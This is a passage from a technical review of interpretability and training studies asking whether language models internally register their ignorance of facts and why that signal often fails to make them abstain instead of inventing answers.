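Removing the feature gave stronger evidence than adding it, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state. If the two are at right angles, the steered state has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the added vector and only 0.45 with the original state, and a model may behave oddly in such an unusual state. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

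As before, the signal is familiarity with a name, so these results don't show that the model uses a signal of missing facts.

### Steering the choice to abstain

A second study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), steered confidence instead of familiarity. It tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in four phases.

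1. Each model answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form, with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and recalibrated it.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma, the only model they steered, on 500 of the questions.
4. The prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10.

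In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, more often when its first-phase confidence had been low. This confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search found relevant text.

GPT-4o was only modestly selective about when to abstain, though. It was right 63.7% of the time when it had to answer and 69.1% of the time when it chose to. Assuming the option to abstain didn't change its answers, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined to answer.

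#### What the steering changed

Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The steering vectors were only 1.5% to 6% as long as the typical hidden state, far shorter than those Ferrando and colleagues used. General disruption is an unlikely explanation because the vectors were so small and steering in opposite directions had opposite effects.

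Part of the effect follows from how the researchers built the vector. For each question, they computed a margin by subtracting the model's confidence in abstaining from its confidence in the best answer. They then subtracted the average hidden state of 25 low-margin answers from that of 25 high-margin ones. In the high-margin group, the average confidence was 0.64 for the chosen answer and 0.12 for abstaining. In the low-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27, so the model came close to abstaining. Adding the vector should therefore change how often the model abstains, whether or not the vector represents anything about what the model knows.

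Both groups also contained only right answers, so the vector doesn't simply mark answers as right or wrong. But this also means the vector doesn't come from comparing questions the model can answer with ones it can't.

To examine how the steering worked, Kumaran and colleagues used a *mediation analysis*, which divides an effect among the intermediate changes that might have produced it. A shift in confidence, defined as the change in confidence in the best answer minus the change in confidence in abstaining, accounted for 67.1% of the effect. A shift in policy, meaning a change in how often the model abstains at a given level of confidence, accounted for 26.2%. Controlling for question difficulty made little difference.

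The 67.1% adds less evidence than it appears to, because the shift in confidence is a change in the same margin used to define the vector. The margin also determined the outcome, since Gemma always chose the most probable option and so abstained exactly when the margin was negative.

A fall in confidence in the answers doesn't rule out a direct push towards abstaining either, since probabilities must add up to one. Before steering, the best answer had an average confidence of 0.37, and abstaining had 0.25. If steering only doubled the weight of the abstention option, confidence in abstaining would rise to 0.50/1.25, or 0.40. Confidence in the best answer would fall to 0.37/1.25, or 0.30, even though the model still compared the four answers in the same way. The probabilities of the answers relative to one another would be a better measure, because a direct push towards abstaining doesn't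 change them.

In the analysis, steering moved probability between answering and abstaining in an orderly way. The effect was largest at layer 31 of 62, so later layers probably process the added vector instead of passing it straight to the output.

The steering was weak at separating known from unknown questions. With the strongest steering towards abstaining, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. With the strongest steering towards answering, it answered 93.0% and got 53.7% right. If the first group of answers stayed the same, the additional ones were right about 51% of the time, not much less often than the first group. A probe on the hidden state used for steering predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a readiness to answer controls abstention than that this readiness tracks ignorance.

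#### Following a stated threshold

The fourth phase changed the stated threshold for answering instead of the hidden state. All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first phase still helped to predict which questions they would decline to answer. They responded more strongly than frontier models did when Kalai and colleagues stated point penalties, although multiple-choice questions with a numbered option to abstain may make abstaining easier.

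The models didn't apply the thresholds exactly. A model that was 80% confident and followed the instruction would switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80%. At that confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 46%, DeepSeek at 76% and Gemma at 54%.

Gemma also hardly responded to the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The results therefore show that some models can use their confidence to decide when to abstain, given a suitable prompt, but not that they ordinarily do.

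### Uncertain and confident errors

Sadeghi and Becker also steered the three models towards "unknown", and counted the effect separately for different kinds of error. They gave the models 4,000 short questions from the dataset PopQA, with a prompt that allowed "I don't know". Each model gave its most probable answer and five sampled ones. If none of the six was correct, they called the error *uncertain* when at most two samples matched the most probable answer and *confident* when at least four did.

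The vector is the average hidden state on questions with no correct answers minus the average on questions with at least one. The table shows how many percentage points the vector added to the abstention rate.

| Answer before steering | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain error | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident error | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Uncertain error, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

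The confident errors responded only slightly, about as much as right answers did. This favours the missing-signal hypothesis for confident errors, because a model with a usable signal should be closer to declining when it is wrong than when it is right. Cheang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a model to decline.

The choice of vector limits this evidence, however. The models had already declined 68% to 92% of the questions with no correct answer, depending on the model. The vector therefore mainly represents the difference between questions the model is about to decline and questions it will get right. A signal specific to confident errors could lie in another direction, and the researchers did not try a vector built from wrong answers alone. They also steered at only one layer in each model. Finally, a strong lead for the wrong answer could have outweighed a real signal.

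The result for uncertain errors favours the unexpressed-signal hypothesis. The same gentle push turned 44% of Llama's uncertain errors into refusals but only 7% of its right answers, so the model must already have been closer to refusing when it was uncertain and wrong. Some of the difference may arise because these answers are unstable, since strong random pushes also affected uncertain errors far more than confident ones. A stricter test would compare uncertain errors with right answers that vary as much between samples.

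The direction that detects "unknown" and the direction that changes it differed less than the corresponding pair for truthfulness. On uncertain errors, the probe's direction had 73–100% of the effect of the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker also translated Qwen's vector into Gemma's hidden states. The translated vector pointed partly away from Gemma's own, with a cosine of −0.36, but still raised abstention on uncertain errors by 7 points, compared with 1 point for a random direction. So more than one direction can produce refusals, and a vector that produces them is not necessarily the signal the model uses.

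Steering had a much larger effect on whether the models answered than on what they answered. For a few of each model's errors, between 33 and 71, the five samples included a correct answer. Steering with the vector corrected 3–11% of these errors, and steering with a random direction corrected 6–9%.

Finally, the researchers tried steering the model only on questions that a probe flagged before the model answered. With the same loss of right answers, this turned more uncertain errors into refusals than steering on every question did. The gain from steering only on flagged questions was 29 points in Llama, 25 in Qwen, and 17 in Gemma, compared with 25, 12, and 15 from steering on every question.

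Flagging questions by the entropy of the first answer token worked about as well overall. In Llama, it kept 40 of the 44 points and cut the loss of right answers by more than half. The entropy also separated uncertain errors from confident ones better than the probe did. So for uncertain errors, much of the signal was already in the output probabilities and was missing only from the model's words.

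## Finding where the signal is lost

Steering can show that a signal affects whether a model answers, but not which parts of the model normally carry the signal or where it stops having an effect. To find out, researchers trace the decision back through the layers.

### Splitting a decision into parts

Every attention head and every MLP adds a vector to the hidden state, so the final hidden state is the sum of the starting vector and all these additions. To score a possible next token, the model multiplies each number in the final state by a weight for that token and adds up the products. Researchers can apply the same weights to the vector from a single head or MLP to find how much it added to the score.

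For the choice between answering and abstaining, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, use the difference between two scores. Let *z<sub>c</sub>* be the highest score of any token that would begin an answer, and *z<sub>a</sub>* the highest score of any token that would begin a refusal. The commit-abstain margin is

Δ = *z<sub>c</sub>* − *z<sub>a</sub>* = κ + Σ *v<sub>k</sub>*

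Here *v<sub>k</sub>* is the contribution of component *k*, and κ covers the starting vector and some constants. The model leans towards answering if Δ is positive and towards abstaining if it is negative.

The table gives invented figures for the questions about the birth years of Henrik Vaalund and Charles Darwin.

| Contribution to the margin | Vaalund | Darwin |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector and constants | +0.5 | +0.5 |
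| MLP in layer 8 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Attention head in layer 14 | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| MLP in layer 18 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Attention head in layer 27 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| MLP in layer 30 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Margin | +1.5 | +5.5 |

The last two components shift the margin towards abstaining by 3.5 for Vaalund but only 0.5 for Darwin, so this model has a signal of its ignorance. But for Vaalund, the earlier components had already raised the margin from 0.5 to 5, so it ends at 1.5 in favour of answering. The first word of an answer is therefore e<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 4.5, times as probable as the first word of a refusal.

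The order of the contributions doesn't change their sum. The push towards abstaining fails here because it is too small, not because it comes late, though a late push leaves fewer layers that could strengthen it.

The method has two weaknesses. Models rescale the final hidden state before scoring tokens, and the calculation treats this rescaling as fixed, although it depends on all the components. The method also counts only what a component adds directly to the scores. If the head in layer 27 raises the score for abstaining because of something that layer 8 computed, the method attributes none of that increase to layer 8.

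### A default that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic also traced indirect effects. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million easier-to-interpret features, and used it to map which features strengthened or weakened which others on a given prompt. They then checked the map by changing the features in the real model.

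When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. Some features pushed towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so Haiku seems to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to this activation. Without the conversation format, Haiku completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

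When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answered "Basketball". Activating the "known" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name seemingly random sports, including chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical". These features resemble those Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma with sparse autoencoders.

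The same mechanism can produce invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Some of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers substantially weakened these features, Haiku declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

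The Karpathy error came from a signal that affected the output but tracked the wrong thing. The "known" features responded to Karpathy's name, not to whether Haiku could recall one of his papers. Giving these features more influence would make such errors more likely. Haiku would need a signal that the particular fact was missing to avoid such errors.

Lindsey and colleagues did not train a probe to look for such a signal, so Haiku may have had one elsewhere. The weaker "known" features for Karpathy could reflect some doubt about his papers, or only that he is less famous than Jordan. Comparing him with an equally famous researcher whose papers Haiku can name would help tell which.

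The evidence for the mechanism comes from a few prompts in one older model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are the successes. They also had to change the features by much more than their natural activity to get interesting effects. Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question was not enough to make Haiku decline to answer, so the map leaves out part of the mechanism.

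Features for "I don't know" can also respond to things other than knowledge. Anthropic's researchers reported on their site, Transformer Circuits Thread, that these features became more active when a Haiku model played a child, even though the model could normally answer the question. The Jacobian lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) on the same site, lists the words that a hidden state tends to make a model produce. It could help show whether an ignorance signal is in a form the model can put into words.

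### Early pushes and late corrections

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that determine whether a model abstains from answering. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. KUQ contains questions with no definitive answer, such as unsolved problems. SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue pair each question with text that may not contain the answer.

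In computing the margin, 17 tokens, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", count as the beginning of a refusal, and every other token counts as the beginning of an answer. The sign of the margin before the first word matched whether the model went on to answer or refuse in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset. But it was positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

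#### Finding the components

The researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and MLP that could scale its output down to zero. They then searched for gate settings that raised the margin on answerable questions and lowered it on unanswerable ones, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They repeated the search twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once to close every gate. A component counted as part of the circuit if its gate resisted the pressure.

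Between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components met this standard, with a median of 5.2%. About a quarter of these were MLPs. Nguyen and colleagues call components whose gates stayed open *commitment-promoting* and those whose gates stayed closed *abstention-promoting*. The commitment-promoting components tended to appear in earlier layers.

They also added up the contributions layer by layer on unanswerable questions. The total rose until about 80% of the way through the model, whether the model answered or declined. It then fell sharply on questions the model declined. On questions the model answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too little to change the decision. The researchers conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because late corrections don't overturn the accumulated push towards answering.

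#### What the two kinds of component do

The layer-by-layer totals fit this account better than the components' names do. Suppose a component adds nothing to the margin on answerable questions and −3 on unanswerable ones. It only ever pushes towards abstaining. But keeping its gate open lowers the margin only on questions where the model should abstain, so the search would label it "commitment-promoting". Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels reflect the difference between the two kinds of question, not the direction in which a component pushes.

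This may explain a result that the researchers call counterintuitive. Removing the commitment-promoting components switched models from abstaining to answering at a rate of 31.7%, and from answering to abstaining at a rate of 3.4%. It also lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when they removed the same number of random components. The components that supposedly promote answering therefore seem to carry much of the signal that makes models decline the right questions.

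Removing the abstention-promoting components also made the model answer more often, with rates of 17.1% and 7.8% for the two kinds of flip, but the AUROC fell by only 0.03. These components seem to promote abstention without distinguishing much between answerable and unanswerable questions.

Strengthening either group was similarly unselective. Moderately amplifying abstention-promoting components reduced the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but increased the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying commitment-promoting components did roughly the reverse. In both cases, the average of the two error rates stayed at about 31%, so amplification changed only how willing models were to answer.

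Larger amplification had a less symmetrical effect. Amplifying commitment-promoting components tenfold almost eliminated wrong refusals, but the model still answered many unanswerable questions even when abstention-promoting components were amplified a thousandfold. The researchers take this as evidence that the abstention-promoting components are too weak on their own. But at such strengths, one component's output dominates the hidden state, so the result may be poor evidence of how the model normally works.

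### How much of the signal reaches the output

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models have signals of unanswerability that fail to control their behaviour. But they calculate the margin from the model's output scores. Its AUROC of about 0.8 therefore shows that a substantial signal has already reached the output. (They also use it to argue that the hidden state contains information about answerability, but as explained at the start, bare information proves little.)

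To see whether more of the signal was available, they trained a small neural network to predict answerability from the separate contributions of the circuit's components. The table compares this network with other methods, using the paper's results averaged over the ten models. The margin's AUROC in the table is lower than the 0.811 given elsewhere in the paper.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
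| Margin, declining if it is below zero | 0.782 | 69% |
| Classifier on random components outside the circuit | 0.757 | 69% |
| HaMI, an earlier detector that reads full hidden states | 0.838 | 79% |
| Classifier on the circuit's components | 0.864 | 81% |

The margin exceeds chance by 0.282 and the circuit classifier exceeds it by 0.364, so by this measure the output scores already contained more than three-quarters of the signal that the classifier found.

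Some of the rest is lost when the model adds the contributions together. Suppose one component contributes +3 on answerable questions and +1 on unanswerable ones, while another contributes −1 and +1. Either contribution alone is enough to tell the two kinds of question apart, but the sum is +2 for both. A classifier given the contributions separately can weight them differently, while the margin gives each a weight of 1.

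The circuit classifier was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin with its threshold at zero. Part of this gain could come from a better threshold rather than better information. The paper doesn't report the margin's accuracy with a threshold chosen using the same labels. As a rough estimate, if the margins for both kinds of question are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.782 allows an accuracy of about 71% at the best threshold. Moving the threshold would then account for only about 2 of the 12.2 points.

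A logistic regression gained 10.6 points. It reweights the contributions and sets a new threshold, but can't model interactions between components. By this estimate, reweighting accounts for most of the improvement, and interactions account for the remaining 1.6 points.

The threshold matters less than one might expect because the models made both kinds of error about equally often. They answered 29.6% of unanswerable questions, according to the figures that fit the paper's accuracy results, and declined 32.0% of answerable ones. Under the same normal curves, raising the threshold until they answered only 10% of unanswerable questions would make them decline about 60% of answerable ones. The models' output scores therefore often failed to distinguish the two kinds of question, so a bias towards guessing doesn't fully explain the errors.

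Most of the classifier's gain also came from correcting unnecessary refusals. It declined 12.7% of answerable questions, down from 32.0%. Its accuracy implies it accepted about 24% of unanswerable ones, down from 29.6%. Because its ranking is better, a stricter threshold could prevent more invented answers instead.

None of the paper's eight baselines uses only the words of the question, so they don't rule out that the classifier partly relies on wording. On two new datasets, the classifier outperformed the margin by about 5 points on HotpotQA and 9 on SelfAware. These results include two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, for which the researchers trained new classifiers. But Kamiński and colleagues found that even a classifier based on word counts could transfer well to SelfAware.

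An informal experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on SelfAware found a much wider gap between hidden states and behaviour. A linear probe on the hidden states classified questions as answerable or unanswerable with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two groups, but the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. The probe's score is weak evidence of an ignorance signal because wording nearly separates the two groups in this dataset. The model also declined 27% of the answerable questions, so its refusals did not distinguish the two groups. A small model graded the refusals, and a person checked only 15 of its judgements, so grading errors may have contributed to these results.

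The unanswerable questions that Llama answered also lay slightly further, on average, towards the "unanswerable" end of the probe's direction than those it declined. If Llama used this direction to decide when to decline, we would expect the reverse. The probe may have found a signal that Llama doesn't use, or only a difference in the style of the questions.

Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, so their results don't cover facts that a model never learned, such as Vaalund's birth year.

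### The same push under two prompts

A prompt can also keep a signal from affecting the answer by making the model reluctant to abstain. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) studied this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images or videos. It used a physics simulator to create 1,404 pairs, each with an answerable item and a closely matched unanswerable one. In half the pairs, the unanswerable video hides the outcome behind a wall or stops too early to show it, for example before a tumbling die settles. In the other half, the video stays the same and only the question changes.

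The standard prompt didn't mention abstaining, while the guided prompt told models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. With the guided prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 83% of the unanswerable items, up from 30%, and wrongly declined 4.2% of the answerable ones, up from 1.5%. GPT-5 Pro declined 64% of the unanswerable items, up from 18%, and wrongly declined 1.7% of the answerable ones, up from 0.7%.

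The vast majority of the extra refusals were on unanswerable items, so both models could identify many unanswerable items that they had answered under the standard prompt. This is strong evidence for an unexpressed signal, although the instruction may also have led the models to check the evidence more carefully.

Probes gave more direct evidence in Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Probes trained on one kind of missing evidence and tested on another scored 0.57 to 0.91. Scores were similar when the researchers used only unanswerable items that the model had answered under the standard prompt, so the probes were not just detecting that the model was about to decline. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best layer for each test after seeing the results.

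#### Steering with and without permission to abstain

They then took the difference between the average hidden states on unanswerable and answerable items, and added this vector while models answered questions about other videos that did show the outcome. The table shows the share of these answerable questions that three open models declined before and after steering, using vectors computed under a standard prompt.

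| Model | Standard prompt | Guided prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 1% | 11% → 54% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3% → 17% | 25% → 39% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 13% → 50% | 16% → 50% |

General disruption probably doesn't explain the effect in Qwen. Under the guided prompt, vectors from videos with hidden outcomes and related items raised refusals to 75%, while equally long vectors from the videos that stopped early raised them to only 15%.

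Pramono and colleagues compare the standard prompt to a gate that stops the signal from producing a refusal. They describe the gate as complete in Qwen, partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA. Steering in the opposite direction still reduced refusals under the standard prompt, so the gate would have to block increases in refusals but not decreases.

The same results are possible without a gate. Under the guided prompt, steering multiplied Qwen's odds of declining by about 9.5, from 11:89 to 54:46. Under the standard prompt, the same multiplier would raise a refusal rate of 0.1%, which rounds to 0%, to about 0.9%, which rounds to 1%. Steering may therefore have had the same effect on the odds under both prompts, but started from a much lower refusal rate under the standard one. In Gemma, steering multiplied the odds by 6.6 under the standard prompt and by only 1.9 under the guided one, the opposite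 of what a gate would do.

The calculation is rough because the percentages combine several datasets. But it shows why steering can have a weak effect on behaviour even when the model uses the signal. Researchers should also measure the margin, because it can change a lot before the first word does.

### Different reasons to decline

A model may decline a question because the question is ambiguous, because the model doesn't know the answer, or because an answer could cause harm. If these refusals share some mechanisms, a vector that changes how often the model declines might act on those mechanisms rather than on a signal of ignorance.

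In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared all three reasons, mainly in the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. For each reason, they wrote pairs of questions that shared a template, then took the difference between the model's average hidden states on the two sides of 64 pairs. For missing knowledge, they made the second question in each pair by replacing a real entity in the first with a fictional one. Adding the resulting vectors in the middle layers generally made the model decline more often, and subtracting them made it decline less often. Random vectors had no effect.

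The three directions overlapped slightly. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine similarity was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. All three are well above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions.

Despite the small overlap, steering with either the vector for missing knowledge or the vector for harm changed all three kinds of refusal. One question was about a made-up character in the film *When We First Met*. Without steering, the model wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall the character, and it expressed uncertainty in its answer. After the researchers subtracted the vector for harm, it wrote that she was a main character and invented an actress who had played her.

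The vector for harm came from questions unrelated to missing knowledge, so it probably acted on something that several kinds of refusal share. This shared part goes beyond the wording of a refusal, since the model's reasoning changed too. It might be a general tendency to question a request, which would resemble the default that Lindsey and colleagues describe in Haiku.

Because of this overlap, a change in refusals after steering is not enough to identify an ignorance signal. A vector specific to missing knowledge should change how often a model declines questions it can't answer without changing how often it refuses harmful requests. Itai and colleagues' vector did not do this. It also came from comparing real entities with fictional ones, so it may partly represent how unfamiliar a name is. Pairs of questions about the same real person, as described earlier, would give a vector less affected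 by name familiarity.

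## What training a model to say "I don't know" reveals

Steering changes a model's behavior on one run, while training changes its parameters and so can permanently connect a signal to the words "I don't know". Suppose a developer trains a model on 200 geography questions, with "I don't know" as the target reply to those it gets wrong. Afterward, the model also says "I don't know" to the chemistry questions it would have gotten wrong, and answers the rest. The 200 labels contain no information about which chemistry questions those are, so the model must have relied on something it could already compute. The signal was therefore probably there before training.

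But what the model could already compute may have been a question's subject rather than a signal of its own ignorance. Suppose a model is tested on equal numbers of geography and chemistry questions, and gets 80% of the geography questions and 20% of the chemistry questions right. After training on both subjects, it answers every geography question and declines every chemistry question. Its accuracy when it answers rises from 50% to 80%, and its choices have an AUROC of 0.80. Within each subject, though, the AUROC is 0.5, because the model has learned only which subject to avoid. Longer training might also create a signal that the original model never computed.

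### Telling the explanations apart

Five checks help to separate these possibilities. The table shows what to expect from each if a single explanation is right.

| Check | The signal already existed | Training created the signal | The model learned which kinds of question to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the model before training | Above the text-only baseline | At the baseline | At the baseline |
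| Vary the number of examples | A few hundred give most of the gain | The gain needs many thousands | A few hundred may be enough |
| Test on unrelated topics | Model declines the right questions within each topic | Success depends on how general the new signal is | No better than chance within a new topic |
| Let only the last layers change | Works about as well as full training | Works worse if the signal needs earlier layers | Works about as well |
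| Train on another model's record | Model's own record works better | Own record may work better, given enough examples | Both records work about equally well |

For the last check, the developer trains one copy of model A to decline the questions A got wrong, and another copy to decline the questions model B got wrong. As in the control for probes, the developer then tests both copies on new questions that only one of the original models can answer. If the first copy is better than the second at declining the questions A gets wrong, the training has used something specific to A.

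If a model learns to say "I don't know" from few examples, that alone is weak evidence that it already had a signal of its ignorance, since a handful of labels can also teach it to decline chemistry questions. Training only the last layers isn't decisive either, because those layers can do some computation themselves. The strongest case for an existing signal would combine three results: a probe finds the signal before training, the model then declines appropriately on new topics, and training on its own record of right and wrong answers works better than training on another model's.

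A failure to learn would not show that the signal was missing, because the labels or the training method might be at fault.

### Early work on stated confidence

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They trained it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, then tested it on questions that involved multiplication and division or had several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208".

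They measured the result with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. On questions with several right answers, GPT-3 scored 0.220, compared with 0.341 for a constant probability chosen on the training set. On multiplication and division, it scored 0.155 and the constant scored 0.153, so training gave no advantage there.

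The labels limit what the experiment can show about ignorance. The target for each question was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, not on that particular question. The researchers note that "10 × 10" could get a low target because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplication. A model could do well in this training by learning which types of question are hard. In a separate comparison, a classifier that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format did almost as well as GPT-3 on questions with several right answers, scoring 0.297 against GPT-3's 0.290 (lower is better). GPT-3 had a clearer advantage on multiplication and division, scoring 0.127 against the classifier's 0.177.

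Lin and colleagues also put examples in the prompt instead of training on them. With 50 examples, GPT-3's calibration was close to that of the trained version. Its parameters had not changed, so the original model must have been able to compute whatever it used. This is better evidence of an existing signal than the fine-tuning result. The researchers call the evidence tentative, and the signal could still be an estimate of how hard a type of arithmetic is.

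Later work trained models directly to refuse. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), for example, built a dataset of "I don't know" answers. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues returned to models' confidence in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) and tested more closely what training teaches. They used LLaMA-2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and exam questions from 57 subjects with the usual answer options removed.

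The first method trained a small network on the last layer's hidden states and left the model unchanged. The others also adjusted the model using LoRA, which trains small additions to the existing parameters. Adjusting the model worked better, and training on 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000. The trained confidence estimates were about as good in the social sciences, which the training data barely covered, as in other fields.

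These results suggest that the models could already compute much of what they needed, but two controls cast doubt on whether this was self-knowledge. In one, Kapoor and colleagues kept the labels but replaced the models' answers in the training data with wrong ones, so only the content of the questions could help predict the labels. Models trained this way did about as well as the probe on unchanged hidden states, though much worse than models trained on the real answers. Learning which questions a model tends to get wrong was therefore enough to match the probe, but the best method also assessed the answers.

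In the other control, Mistral 7B learned to predict LLaMA-2 7B's mistakes better than LLaMA-2 7B did. Classifiers using vectors from general-purpose sentence encoders also matched the probe. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the learned confidence is probably not specific to the model. LLaMA could still have had a signal of its own. Mistral may know more, and a model that knows more can grade another model's answers without access to how that model produced them.

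### Large gains in calibration

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by reinforcement learning. The program samples several answers to each question, gives each a reward and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In this case, each answer came with a stated probability *p*. The reward was 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the average reward is

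*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*²

The average score is highest when *p* equals *q*. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.09 on average if it states 30% confidence and -0.27 if it states 90%.

Training reduced the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 0.345 to 0.358. The reported starting ECE is probably too low, because an ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.52 before training (0.869 minus 0.345). In other evaluations in the paper, the ECE fell from 0.357 to 0.036 and from 0.647 to 0.133, so the improvement is large in any case.

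A model can have a low ECE without a useful signal. Stating 35.8% confidence for every answer would bring the ECE to zero, but the Brier score would be 0.230. The trained model scored better, at 0.166, so its confidence did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between its stated confidence and the share of right answers in repeated samples also rose, from 0.18 to 0.52.

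#### Whether the signal was already there

Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a confidence-related structure that the model already had. They compared the hidden states before and after training using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same geometry. At the position where the model states its confidence, CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer. They also converted the hidden states at that position into token probabilities, layer by layer. Before training, the model gave high confidence to both right and wrong answers, but afterwards it gave low confidence to many of the wrong ones.

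Neither measurement shows that the signal existed before training. The second shows that the output changed, which was already clear from the calibration scores. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which hidden states vary most, so training could add a small new signal without changing CKA much. Linear CKA, the usual form, can stay above 0.99 even when a new direction accounts for 1% of the variation.

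A baseline elsewhere in the paper is better evidence. The researchers trained a detector of wrong answers on the original model's hidden states. Based on the published figures, it flagged 86% of wrong answers and about 28% of right ones. A classifier that used surface features of the responses flagged 96% of wrong answers, but also about 83% of right ones. So the hidden states helped separate right answers from wrong ones before the reinforcement learning, though some of that separation could come from how hard the questions are for any model.

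In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. This time CKA fell in the late layers, and they conclude that training created a new internal state. That state might be a new signal of ignorance, or it might only prepare the model to write the marker.

### A failed experiment and its rescue

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) probed Gemma 3 4B before training it. The model gave near-maximum confidence for 98% of its answers to TriviaQA questions, and this stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554. The entropy of the first token's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701, and the best probe, at the last answer token in a middle layer, reached 0.837.

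Cacioli registered the training plan before collecting the evaluation data. Gemma answered each of 2,000 questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The plan then excluded every question whose most common answer was wrong, to avoid training the model on false statements.

The training failed by the registered criterion. The AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Of the 1,107 questions left after the filter, 963 had a target of 95%. The model therefore had few examples from which to learn when to express doubt, and it could do well in training by stating 95% almost every time. Without the probe, the failure could have looked like evidence for a missing signal.

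After seeing this result, Cacioli removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. On new TriviaQA questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774. The model now almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% when it stated 95%. Training with the targets shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so practice in writing percentages doesn't explain the improvement.

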